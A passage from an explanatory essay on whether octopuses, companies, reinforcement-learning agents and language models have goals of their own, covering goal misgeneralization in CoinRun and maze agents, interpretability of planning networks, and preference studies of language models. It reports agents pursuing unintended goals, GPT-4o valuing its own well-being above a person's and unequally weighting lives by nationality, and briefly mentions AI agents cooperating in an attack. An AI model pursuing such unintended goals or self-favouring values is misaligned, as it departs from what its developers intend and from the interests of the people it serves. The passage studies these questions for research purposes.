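Octopuses are also less solitary than they are usually described. As many as sixteen have lived close together at Octopolis, a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, in dens dug into a bed of discarded shells. David Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Matthew Lawrence filmed their disputes and found that octopuses that turned dark and stood tall were more likely to attack, while pale ones tended to retreat. Some octopuses there throw silt and shells, which sometimes hit their neighbours. Experiments cited by Amodio and colleagues show that octopuses change how they treat one another after repeated meetings.

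Roy Caldwell and colleagues reported in 2015 that pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus sometimes shared a den in captivity, and that females kept eating and laying eggs for months. Female octopuses commonly fast and lay only one clutch, but this species shows that having an octopus's nervous system does not guarantee either behavior.

Octopuses also hunt alongside fish. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2024) analysed 13 such hunts by day octopuses on coral reefs. The fish explored and found places to search, while the octopus largely decided whether the group moved. The octopus could reach into crevices and drive out prey that the fish could not get at. Octopuses also punched some of their partners, especially fish that stayed nearby without helping.

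Neither kind of gathering shows that octopuses want company. The shell bed has good dens in an area with few others, and there is plenty of food nearby, so the residents may only be tolerating each other. An octopus may hunt with fish only because they help it find prey. A better test would measure how hard an octopus works to reach a familiar neighbour when it has no food, den or mate to gain. The observations so far show that an octopus can take account of others when it pursues food or shelter, which is less than the attachment a rat shows to its cagemate.

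### What carries over to minds that did not evolve

Octopuses have a very different nervous system from humans, but their aims are fairly ordinary. They look for food and shelter, avoid what has hurt them, and sometimes play. A machine with an unfamiliar internal structure might therefore also have familiar aims, and its structure alone would be poor evidence against this.

But Kershenbaum's argument about animals on other planets already explains these aims, since octopuses also evolved in bodies that needed food and could be injured. That explanation would not apply to a machine, so we can't use the similarity between octopuses and humans to estimate how close a machine's aims would be to ours.

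Octopuses are more useful for estimating what evolution tends to do. Godfrey-Smith told Quartz that it matters whether consciousness arises easily or is an extremely strange accident. Human minds are weak evidence on that question, because anyone who asks it must have a mind, however unlikely minds are. The same is true of complex motivation. Octopuses avoid this problem because people could have evolved and asked the question on a planet without them. Their large brains and flexible aims, which evolved separately from ours, are therefore evidence that evolution can produce such animals repeatedly, at least from the kind of worm that was our common ancestor.

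## Companies as agents with their own goals

Companies and states have no bodies and no evolutionary ancestors, so the usual reasons for expecting an animal to want food and safety do not apply to them. Some writers think companies and states are non-human agents with goals of their own. If so, people have lived alongside such agents for centuries.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's hypothetical example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine never considered whether its plan was a good idea. Then he decided that corporations were already machines of this kind, because they pursue growth and market share without considering the consequences. He grants that corporations are run by people who can presumably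 reflect on what they do, but he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

The novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a talk the same month, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He says a company can replace its employees much as a body replaces its cells, and can dismiss a chief executive who damages it. He treats revenue as an instrumental goal because, whatever a company makes, without revenue it goes bankrupt or a larger company takes it over. He adds that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, pursue several things at once, including their official purpose, profit, expansion and whatever the current boss wants.

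In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) puts companies and future AI systems in a broad class of non-human optimizers, along with evolution and electoral politics. But he warns against taking the likeness too far, and he objects to Chiang using it to dismiss fears about AI. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that this is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

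Alexander's class is too broad to settle whether companies have motivations. Evolution produces animals that are good at reproducing, but it does not want anything. If companies differ from evolution in this respect, something in how they make decisions must justify speaking of their goals as well as their employees' goals.

### Three judges

In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents over and above the people in them. Their argument starts from a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified. Pettit extends the puzzle to other groups in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003).

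Three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for an injury. The law makes him liable if his negligence caused the injury and he also had a duty of care towards the injured person. Otherwise he is not liable. The judges hold these views:

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
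| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on all three questions, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant would owe nothing if the court voted only on liability, but would have to pay if it voted on the two premises and applied the law to the results. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or make sure that its own views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

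Any rule that looks only at how many judges accept a statement, and treats all statements alike, will have the same problem as majority voting. If two votes out of three are enough for the court to accept a statement, it accepts that the defendant caused the harm and that he had a duty of care, but also that he is not liable, since two judges think so. If two votes are not enough, the court can't accept that he caused the harm. If it has to take a view either way, it must accept that he did not, although only one judge thinks so. By the same rule, one vote is enough to find him liable, so the court holds him liable for harm it has concluded he did not cause.

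List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a question usually cannot depend only on its members' judgments on that question. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the equipment works and the third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the purchase. But two workers accept each condition, so if the chair takes a vote on each one and applies the agreed rule, the company buys equipment that none of its members thinks it should buy.

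In a second company, all three workers might oppose the purchase because they consider the danger trivial. The votes on the purchase would be the same as in the first company, but this company would not buy the equipment. To predict the group's decision, one also has to know what its members think about the related questions. Their views and the group's procedure still fully determine the result, so the argument does not require a group mind separate from its members.

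### Why groups need to be consistent

Pettit thinks a group with a purpose can't realistically put up with contradictions. It has to make judgments about what to do, and over time it builds up a record of them. Eventually, its earlier judgments will imply an answer to a new question, and a majority may prefer a different answer.

Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide about other spending. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting elsewhere, another wants to cut defence and spend the money elsewhere, and the third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each has a workable budget. But if the party decides each issue by majority vote, it will promise to spend more on both without raising taxes. Pettit argues that it would be ridiculed, and that its policies would work against each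 other. It can sometimes withdraw an old promise, but if it did so whenever one became inconvenient, nobody would take its promises seriously. So it has to let its past judgments settle some new questions, even against its members' current wishes.

Pettit uses this to answer the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talk about a group's beliefs and intentions is only a way of talking about its members. For Quinton, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are. Pettit replies that a simple sum of opinions can be inconsistent in ways that an agent can't be for long. An agent gives up a belief when it meets contrary evidence, draws conclusions from what it accepts and acts on them. A group that manages its judgments in this way behaves like an agent, and its judgments may differ from those of everyone in it. He admits that such a group is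 an unusual agent, since it has no senses of its own and has views only on matters related to its purpose.

The argument fits courts better than it fits most companies. In many companies, one person makes the important decisions. If that person is consistent, there is no dilemma to solve, and the company's judgments could just be that person's. But a new chief executive inherits contracts and plans from the last one, and boards often decide by voting. Companies therefore also face pressure to stay consistent over time, though it may not produce many decisions that everyone in the company opposes. Real political parties also survive more contradictions than Pettit's example suggests.

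### Artificial agents made of people

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats companies as a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. He counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. People, robots and companies can all meet these conditions, despite being made of very different things.

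List supports this with an argument from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that seek profit. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. His claim doesn't cover every group, because individual goals can explain what some groups do, such as villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need.

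List is mainly interested in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks we should sometimes hold the company itself responsible, and perhaps also an AI system that causes harm when the people around it have been careful. We learn much less about motivation from the ferry case, because an organization can cause something that neither it nor its members wanted, and the company was not trying to sink its ship.

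### Whether only the members want anything

People write, interpret and enforce a company's goals. Founders choose its purpose, managers decide what that means in practice, and owners can replace managers who ignore it. Pettit considers a similar doubt, that an apparent agent might only be carrying out instructions from outside. He replies that a group forms its judgments internally, through its own procedures. That is a good answer to the doubt about outside control, but it doesn't help much to show that a company's motivations are non-human, because the people inside the company are human too.

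Unlike brain cells, the members of a group can also refuse to cooperate. Employees resign, leak documents and quietly ignore instructions. Members can manipulate the group's procedure too. Suppose the court votes only on the premises. Judge A believes the defendant caused the harm but doesn't think he should have to pay. If she votes "no" on causation, against her real opinion, only Judge C supports that premise and the defendant doesn't have to pay. Someone who treated the court as an agent with its own opinion about causation would misunderstand the verdict, which depended on what Judge A wanted.

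Stross's point about replaceable staff is a partial answer. A company that loses an employee over an instruction can often find another who will carry it out. But the replacement is also human, so the company can do only what some of the people it can hire are willing to do. That rules out less than one might hope, since people do many things for a salary that they would not otherwise choose to do.

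Alternatively, "the company wants revenue" may merely summarize incentives. Managers receive bonuses when profits rise, and employees keep their jobs by pleasing managers. Companies that earn too little disappear, so the survivors would appear to seek revenue even if they only followed fixed habits that happened to be profitable, much as natural selection has matched the sensors of bacteria to useful foods.

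List would reply that explanations in terms of the company's goals are indispensable. Whether they are depends largely on how strictly we take that word. In principle, we could explain a price rise by describing the incentives and beliefs of every manager involved, just as we could explain a rat's choice cell by cell. But the individual explanation is much easier to get for a company. A journalist can often find out who proposed a decision and what that person hoped to gain, and the answer may be more informative than any statement about the company's goals. The company's goal is most useful for predicting things that don't depend on who holds which job. We can expect most firms to look for a cheaper supplier when their costs rise, even if we know nothing about their managers. So the case for attributing goals to companies is reasonable, but weaker than the case for rats.

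### Different from each member, but still human

Companies do fairly well on the test of motivation. Stross observes that they usually make money by selling things, but when that becomes difficult, some try to change the regulations through lobbying or bribery. In 2023, after European rulings restricted its use of personal data for advertising, Facebook's owner Meta began selling an ad-free subscription in Europe. This suggests that advertisements were a means to revenue, and that the company looked for another when the law restricted the first. Chiang had thought that showing advertisements was Facebook's real goal, because it offered no paid version without them. A honeybee swarm can also have a preference that no single scout has, but Meta's managers could discuss the aim of raising revenue and plan for it.

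The mechanism has human origins. In a traditional company, people do the wanting, remembering and planning, and the votes and contracts that connect them are human inventions. Computers now do some of this work, but Stross notes that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half. Companies' goals also depend on human design, since people choose them and laws limit them. A vote's outcome can surprise everyone who took part, as it did the three workers, but it still results from human opinions and a procedure that humans agreed on.

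A company's aims are also fairly close to human ones. Many people want money, and some want more of it however much they have. List suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may match the self-interested agent of economic theory better than any actual person does. Such a firm would be unusual mainly because it lacks other concerns, such as friends and children, that compete with the desire for money. Real companies are less single-minded, if Stross is right that they have several agendas. A group can also differ from every one of its members and still want something that people commonly want. The company that bought equipment against the wishes of all its owners, for example, was weighing safety against pay, as ordinary workers do.

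This makes companies poor evidence about how often a new process would produce human-like aims. List himself notes that humans are the parts of a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. Once running, such a system may need little or no human participation. The people in a company bring their own values to work, and those values can restrain the company. A machine has no human parts, so it would need some other source of the same restraint.

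Alexander's remarks about Facebook are more useful for thinking about machines. Facebook's employees know that its users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This makes it a real counterpart to the fictional pebble-sorters' AI, which could recognise a correct heap without caring about it.

The three judges in the puzzle need not be human. Three computer programs that voted in the same way would also have to choose between following each vote and staying consistent. A group of AI agents, such as those that cooperated in an attack in July 2026, could therefore have collective attitudes without any human members, although the agents' individual aims might still come from human data and design.

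## Game-playing programs trained without human examples

Unlike a company, a small program that learns a video game by trial and error has no human members. It also has no ancestors and has never processed human-written text. It starts as a neural network with random weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts using only the rewards in the game. Human data therefore has little influence on what the program ends up pursuing.

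A game-playing program trained without human examples still owes a lot to human design, because a programmer chooses the reward and builds the world in which the program can earn it. Researchers have shown that some of these programs skilfully pursue something other than what their programmers rewarded. This makes them more interesting as examples of non-human motivation, since we would learn little from them if they always pursued what was rewarded.

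### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained a program, or agent, to play CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

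The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent ran and jumped as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct, but during training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same points, so the agent could not learn from the points which one was the goal.

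An agent that runs through a whole level will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent was not choosing the wall over the coin.

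When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

It is a little surprising that 2% is enough. An agent that missed every moved coin would lose only 0.2 of its 10 points on average, so correcting it would barely raise the average score that training maximizes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the agent's worst expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. Rare levels with a moved coin would then count heavily. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its theoretical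 setting, while maximizing the average does not. In simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

### Walls, gems and keys

Going right and reaching the wall also earned the same points in training. To distinguish the two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

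Agents of this kind have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change it. Yet the actor ran straight past the wall. It is hard to say what goal such an agent has, because its two parts learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. Neither choice was clearly a mistake, since nothing in its training indicated which feature mattered.

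In a third game, only opening chests earned points, and each chest took one key to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent score. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This looks like an instrumental goal that has become a final one, as when someone keeps accumulating money they will never spend, though the agent may never have treated keys as a means to anything.

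### Cheese or the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. For one agent, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what this agent's network did when the cheese could be anywhere. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the opening essay of *Shard Theory*, supervised the project.

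The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separated. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separated, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the network more than its walking distance would suggest, as though the network responded to how near the cheese looked.

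The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through its calculations, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. By comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, the researchers found 11 channels with high numbers at the cheese's location.

A channel could follow the cheese without affecting the network's choices, so the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they evidently carried some other information too.

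In one experiment, the researchers changed a single number out of 32,768. They set the value at one spot in one of the channels to +5.5, and the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and spots far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other circuits for finding cheese.

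These edits changed where the network went, but probably not its goal. Raising a number in a channel seems to make the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and it often acted as if there were none in the maze. Similarly, a hungry person who doesn't notice a sandwich walks past it but is still hungry. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese, as one might have expected if the vector measured desire.

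### Networks that plan

A network that steers towards cheese could be reacting only to the current image at each move. In 2025, researchers found stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained only on reward in a box-pushing game, with no built-in model of how the game works. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated their consequences and let the result guide what it did. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal numbers whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These predictions often formed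 connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short route that was blocked with a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They edited its internal plan to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never step on and the long route as the one it would take. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with about 30% after random edits of the same size. Changing the route of a box was harder, with success rates between 56% and 81%.

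*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. Individual channels store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. Other parts of the network extend these paths one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a path, erasing its last few steps. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Strengthening the connections that extend paths let the network, which had trained on ten-by-ten boards, solve a forty-by-forty level.

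This agent does well on the test of motivation that uses blocked routes and changed surroundings. Bush and colleagues found that it planned in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. However, it pursues exactly what its programmers rewarded, getting boxes onto targets. The evidence of planning is weaker for the agents with more unusual aims, such as running right.

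### Goal or habit

Psychologists who study rats distinguish goals from habits, and many link this to two kinds of learning. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an influential proposal in which goal-directed behaviour is model-based, meaning it relies on predicting an action's consequences, while habits are model-free, meaning they rely on how well the action was rewarded in the past. The CoinRun agent was trained by a model-free method, so on this view it should have only habits. But the Sokoban agent's training was also model-free, and it evidently learned to predict consequences. We therefore can't tell from the kind of training alone whether an agent has a goal.

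A chess program shows that planning and something like habit can exist in one network. Leela Chess Zero learned from games it played against itself, though its designers gave it the rules and the aim of winning. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that its network looks ahead to future moves, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to longer sequences and alternative moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the network's final move was different.

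Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Yet in 97% of them, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the winning move more highly. When the researchers pushed the network away from its learned preference for safe play, it recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Safe play is usually sensible, but the network seems to have learned a tendency towards it strong enough to override a solution it had already found. These results are for the network alone, which the full program normally combines with a separate search through possible moves.

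For agents whose insides nobody has examined, Langosco and colleagues suggest a statistical test. It compares two explanations of a path *τ* through a maze. An agent might have followed it to pursue some reward *R*, or a "device" might have followed a fixed rule *d* that links what it senses to what it does next. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the candidates:

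*P*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *R*) *P*(*R*)

*P*(*τ* | device) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *d*) *P*(*d*)

The researchers tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be had a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. CoinRun would also be hard for it, because "move right and jump over things" is a simple rule that explains the agent's behaviour about as well as a goal does.

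Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a grid with cheese. Even if it heads straight for the cheese, it might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and these possibilities can always be divided further. This is a real difficulty, as the wall in CoinRun shows. But an experimenter can still distinguish any two descriptions that predict different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did by letting the agent pass through the wall. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal perfectly and that the experimenter can design its surroundings. Since real agents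 are imperfect, experiments will usually leave more than one possible description of the goal.

The most direct way to separate a goal from a habit is outcome devaluation. The CoinRun test doesn't qualify, even though running to the end of the level no longer earned points. The agent's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had no way to learn this. A rat that had never found out the sugar was bad would also keep pressing the lever.

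*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run the test on a machine. The experimenter trains an agent to earn an outcome and then, in a separate phase, sets the reward for that outcome to zero. For the maze network, one could train an agent to find two foods, then let it learn in a small empty room that one of them had become worthless. The agent would then return to the maze without further training. If it had pursued the worthless food as an outcome, it should stop taking the routes that lead to that food but still go to the other one, which serves as a control, as it did for the rats with two levers. Even if the result were clear, the experimenter would need to look inside the network, because a simple task like this has many possible solutions. The agent might, for example, have learned only to turn away from the sight of one food.

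### How early training leaves a mark

If an agent has something like values, its preferences should form a consistent ranking. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents. Each had learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most had then learned to reach a second object. The researchers put the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

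They gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose *A* over *B* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the rewarded object is worth a fixed amount, *v*. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. An agent trained on a red diamond comes to value red and diamonds at *v*/2 each. When it then trains on a red cross, which is already worth *v*/2 because it is red, red and the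 cross each gain *v*/4. Red is now worth 3*v*/4, the cross *v*/4 and the diamond still *v*/2. The agent therefore values a red cross at *v* but a red diamond at 5*v*/4, so it prefers its old goal to the new one.

Real agents do not follow this simplified example exactly, because they learn some features more easily than others. A version of the model that ignored training order predicted their choices almost as well, so the order matters but explains only a small part of the variation. Still, someone who knew only the latest reward would often misjudge what these agents seek.

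### Why a toy world tells us little about capable minds

These agents have aims that their programmers did not intend, such as reaching the top-right corner of a maze, which hardly any human wants for its own sake. But the network learned to seek the corner because a researcher had put the cheese there. The strange aims came from coincidences in worlds that people had built and that contained little else to pursue. Human design therefore shaped these agents more than their lack of human data suggests.

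Their aims are also hard to predict even from one toy world to another. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the right colour to the right shape, while Brown and Young's agents usually gave more weight to shape. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and they expect some of their findings to depend on the network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. If the preference between colour and shape can reverse from one set of mazes to another, we can't infer much from these agents about what a mind with a rich understanding of the world would come to want.

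A more capable system could be more or less likely to learn a mistaken goal. It would probably train on many more kinds of situation, and the CoinRun results suggest that even a little variety can remove a mistaken goal. But Langosco and colleagues expect complex environments to contain many things that merely tend to accompany reward. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. A capable system could also understand what its designers meant and not care, like the pebble-sorters' AI. The CoinRun experiments cannot show how likely that is, because their agent may not even represent the coin.

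## What language models prefer when asked to choose

Researchers could learn what the CoinRun agent was pursuing only by watching it play or studying its network. With a language model, they can also ask it to choose between almost any two events they can describe, which allows much broader tests than a game world containing little more than a coin and a wall.

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model prefers, however. If a model responds that it values kindness, the response may reflect training text in which many people said the same, and developers have usually rewarded replies that human raters liked. Researchers therefore look for consistent patterns across thousands of choices. Heylighen's "acquired preferences" would be enough to produce such patterns, whether or not the model feels anything.

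### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions the researchers had put together. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to a group of AIs.

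Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers tested 8,965 of them, focusing on pairs that seemed close or included outcomes they had rarely compared. They asked about each pair twenty times, ten times in each order, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. Choosing the kayak in 15 of the 20 trials counted as a 75% preference for it.

People who answer such questions are inconsistent too, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to deal with this in 1927. In his model, the worth of an outcome *x* varies from one comparison to the next around a mean *μ*(*x*), with a variance *σ*²(*x*). The chooser takes whichever outcome seems worth more at that moment. If both values follow a normal distribution and vary independently, their difference is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

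Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference in means is 1 and the square root of the summed variances is about 1.41, so the ratio is 0.71 and the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

If a third outcome, *z*, has a mean of −1 and the same variance, the model should choose *y* over *z* 76% of the time and *x* over *z* 92% of the time. Real choices can contradict these predictions. If a model chose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*, no set of means would fit.

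A version of *Utility Engineering* that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS compares the results with random answers. The researchers fitted the means and variances to choices between some pairs of outcomes and used them to predict choices between others. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with a quarter of cases if each choice were a coin flip.

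Larger models were more consistent. The researchers measured scale by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, which correlated at about 0.76 with the accuracy of the predictions. Models with higher scores also came closer to the standard theory of rational choice. They valued a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at roughly the average value of its possible results.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. Autenrieth wrote 144 scenes from teaching, such as an AI that lets a pupil discover a rule and one that explains it. He asked the model to choose between the scenes in each of the 10,296 pairs, ten times per pair. In 99.78% of the triples he sampled, the choices contained no cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted values matched 92.79% of the choices. Some of this consistency was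 easy to achieve, because a third of the scenes followed a principle of good teaching and another third broke one.

These results show that the answers aren't random, but a model could rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them. It could be estimating how good each outcome would seem to a typical person. Larger models know more about people, so they would also make these estimates more consistently. The pebble-sorters' AI could likewise have ranked heaps perfectly without caring about pebbles.

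One of the experiments on means and ends shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small stories, each with two beginnings and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. Larger models rated the beginnings much as if they valued each one for the endings it made likely. When the researchers changed the odds so that hard work made a promotion less likely, this pattern largely disappeared. They concluded that the models valued some outcomes as means to others. But anyone who knows that promotions are good and that hard work leads to them would give the same ratings without having any stake in Bob's career.

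### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed finding concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, and described the value of *N* lives in country *X* with the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the country. An exchange rate follows by finding the numbers at which two curves have equal value. If two countries have the same *a*, then *N* lives in the first are worth as much as *M* lives in the second when

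*N* / *M* = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. In a similar comparison using years of healthy life, it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

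In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the finding about nationality arose because the model had no neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions. When it had four possible answers, each favouring one country to some degree, it again preferred some countries to others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that every time.

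Mazeika and colleagues also address the objection that models' choices depend on the order of the options. Even the best models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for. For example, GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Always answering "A" therefore seems to indicate indifference when the model can't give that as an answer. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50% preference for each outcome, and the fitted values predicted the models' other choices much better after this correction.

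This does not fully answer Khan and colleagues. If GPT-4o were indifferent to nationality and expressed it by always answering "A", the averages should have shown no preference between countries, but its forced choices leaned towards some. The lean may reflect a real but weak preference, or the model may produce it only because it has to answer. The answer "No preference" is not reliable evidence of the model's values either. Human raters would very probably have rewarded a refusal to rank lives by nationality, so the model could have learned that answer regardless of what guides its other choices.

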